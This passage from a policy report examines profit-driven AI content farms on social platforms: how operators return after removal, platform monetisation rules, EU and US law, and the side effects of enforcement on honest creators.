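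Profit-driven operators come back too. The Vietnamese company BeeUp still appeared to own many Facebook pages a year after Swedish investigators exposed it. After the Jessica Foster account disappeared from Instagram, other accounts copied it, some of them possibly run by people unconnected to the original. Profit-driven operations differ from state-driven ones in that a profitable method can return without the operator who invented it, so stopping one farm does little if a tutorial for its method is still online.

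None of the studies described so far directly compares how often profit-driven and state-driven operators return, and their figures can't be combined to do so because they measure different things. What to Fix's 84% figure covers pages that regained pay without ever leaving Facebook. The Stanford Internet Observatory found five of 90 foreign-run accounts still active on X, but Meta had identified those accounts and X had to decide for itself whether to remove them.

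A platform could make the comparison by taking every network it removed in one year, having investigators classify each network's motive without knowing what happened next, and counting how many returned within six months on the same devices or payment accounts. The formula predicts that profit-driven operators would return less often where new accounts are costly, while state-driven operators would return at a similar rate everywhere. If both groups responded equally to cost, the prediction would be wrong.

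### What the rules require

Most large platforms had policies on AI-generated content in 2025, but few had rules about paying for it. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) collected the published policies of 40 popular social media platforms between April and June 2025. Twenty-seven had explicit policies on AI-generated material. Of those, 25 applied their existing rules to it, 18 covered labels or disclosure, and six restricted earnings. Those six were mostly sites for creative work or sharing knowledge, whereas farms earn mainly on the big social networks.

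The study predates X's war-video rule and YouTube's newer policies, so it is a useful baseline but not a guide to current rules. It also covers platforms' written rules but not how they applied them. Maldita's Carlos Hernández-Echevarría thinks enforcement is the real problem. TikTok already bans misleading synthetic media and the sale of accounts, but Tech and Social Cohesion's *When Polarization Pays* quotes him as saying there is a "massive hole in enforcement".

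The EU's Digital Services Act gives regulators a way to press platforms on this. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks their services create, including risks to elections and civic debate, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. But the law does not specifically require platforms to report on creator payments, and What to Fix argues that platforms' risk assessments have largely ignored these payments. Meta has also signed the EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation, which includes a commitment to "demonetize disinformation". The Bosnian findings are a reason for regulators to ask how Meta does this, especially since most administrators of at least 13 of the fact-checked accounts were in Croatia, an EU country, according to Meta's own data.

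The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI tools to mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that AI was used. As adopted in 2024, the Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for these duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed giving AI systems already on the market more time to add the marks.

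These duties can apply to an operator in Vietnam if people in the EU see the videos. In practice, a regulator would have to identify the operator and collect a fine from someone with no business in Europe. The duty on AI companies is easier to enforce because there are fewer AI companies than operators, and many want European customers. But operators can remove the marks or use a tool whose maker ignores the law. China goes further. According to Gao and colleagues, it was the only country with nationwide rules requiring labels on all AI-generated content that people share online.

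American law does not clearly cover AI-generated soldiers. It is a federal crime to pretend to be an officer or employee of the United States and then act in that role or use it to obtain money. An operator who sells subscriptions in a soldier's name might be breaking this law, but a court would have to decide whether running an AI character counts as pretending to be a soldier.

The law on false claims to medals is narrower still. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down an earlier Stolen Valor Act, which had made it a crime to lie about military honours even if the liar gained nothing. Congress replaced it in 2013 with the present law, which requires an intent to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit. A video of an AI veteran wearing a Purple Heart and asking for likes may fall outside it, since it is doubtful that a like is a tangible benefit. Ordinary fraud law more clearly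 covers the sellers who passed off printed flags as a wounded veteran's handiwork, because they lied to customers for money, but prosecuting them across borders would still be hard.

### Mistakes and side effects

Stricter enforcement also affects people who have done nothing wrong. Constantin reports that YouTube creators who make everything themselves but never show their faces have complained that the action against AI slop is hurting them too. YouTube has tested a survey that asks viewers to rate videos for AI slop on a five-point scale. If viewers can't reliably recognise AI, as the comments on the AI soldier videos suggest, some will rate human work as slop.

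Meta has a similar problem with removals. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta's automated moderation has deleted Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and that people who appeal often find another AI system handling the appeal. Meta says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. If people produced 200 billion pieces, 0.1% would be 200 million. The percentage is also a share of everything people posted, so it does not show what share of Meta's removals were wrong.

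Even a small error rate would affect many creators. Facebook paid around 16.2 million accounts in 2025. If nearly all of them were honest and a new check wrongly flagged 1%, about 160,000 would lose their pay. Losing an account would often hurt an honest creator more than a farm, because a real person usually has only one channel, tied to their own name and face, while an operator with 40 accounts can carry on with the rest.

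War reporters could lose pay under X's rule. A journalist might use an AI tool to clean up the sound on a genuine video, and the tool might leave metadata that X treats as a sign of fakery. Another might post an AI fake to debunk it. X allows appeals, but a freelancer could still lose weeks of income during the events that people most need reported. X could easily reduce this risk by having a person check the video before stopping payment.

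Operators can also switch to characters or sites that the rules don't cover. YouTube's rule on AI experts gives a farm a reason to replace an invented economist with an invented truck driver who talks about the same budget. Jessica Foster's operator moved the character to Fanvue after losing her OnlyFans page. The new character or site may earn less, so a rule can reduce a farm's profits even when it doesn't stop the farm.

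Many removals happen only after someone outside the company complains. Meta took down the Vietnamese pages about Australian politics after AFP asked about them, and the AI soldier accounts disappeared after PolitiFact contacted the platforms. In a test by NATO StratCom COE, researchers showed TikTok a sample of their posts, and the fake engagement disappeared from those posts but remained on the others. Ordinary users have less influence. When the researchers reported a sample of the fake accounts, no platform removed more than a quarter of them, and X removed only 2.5%.

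An operator's risk of removal depends heavily on whether a journalist notices the operation. Reporters tend to notice large accounts, so someone with 50 small pages may be safer than someone with one big one. Reporters also work mostly in a few languages, so a farm that posts in a language with few fact-checkers can expect to keep its accounts longer, even if its posts break the same rules.
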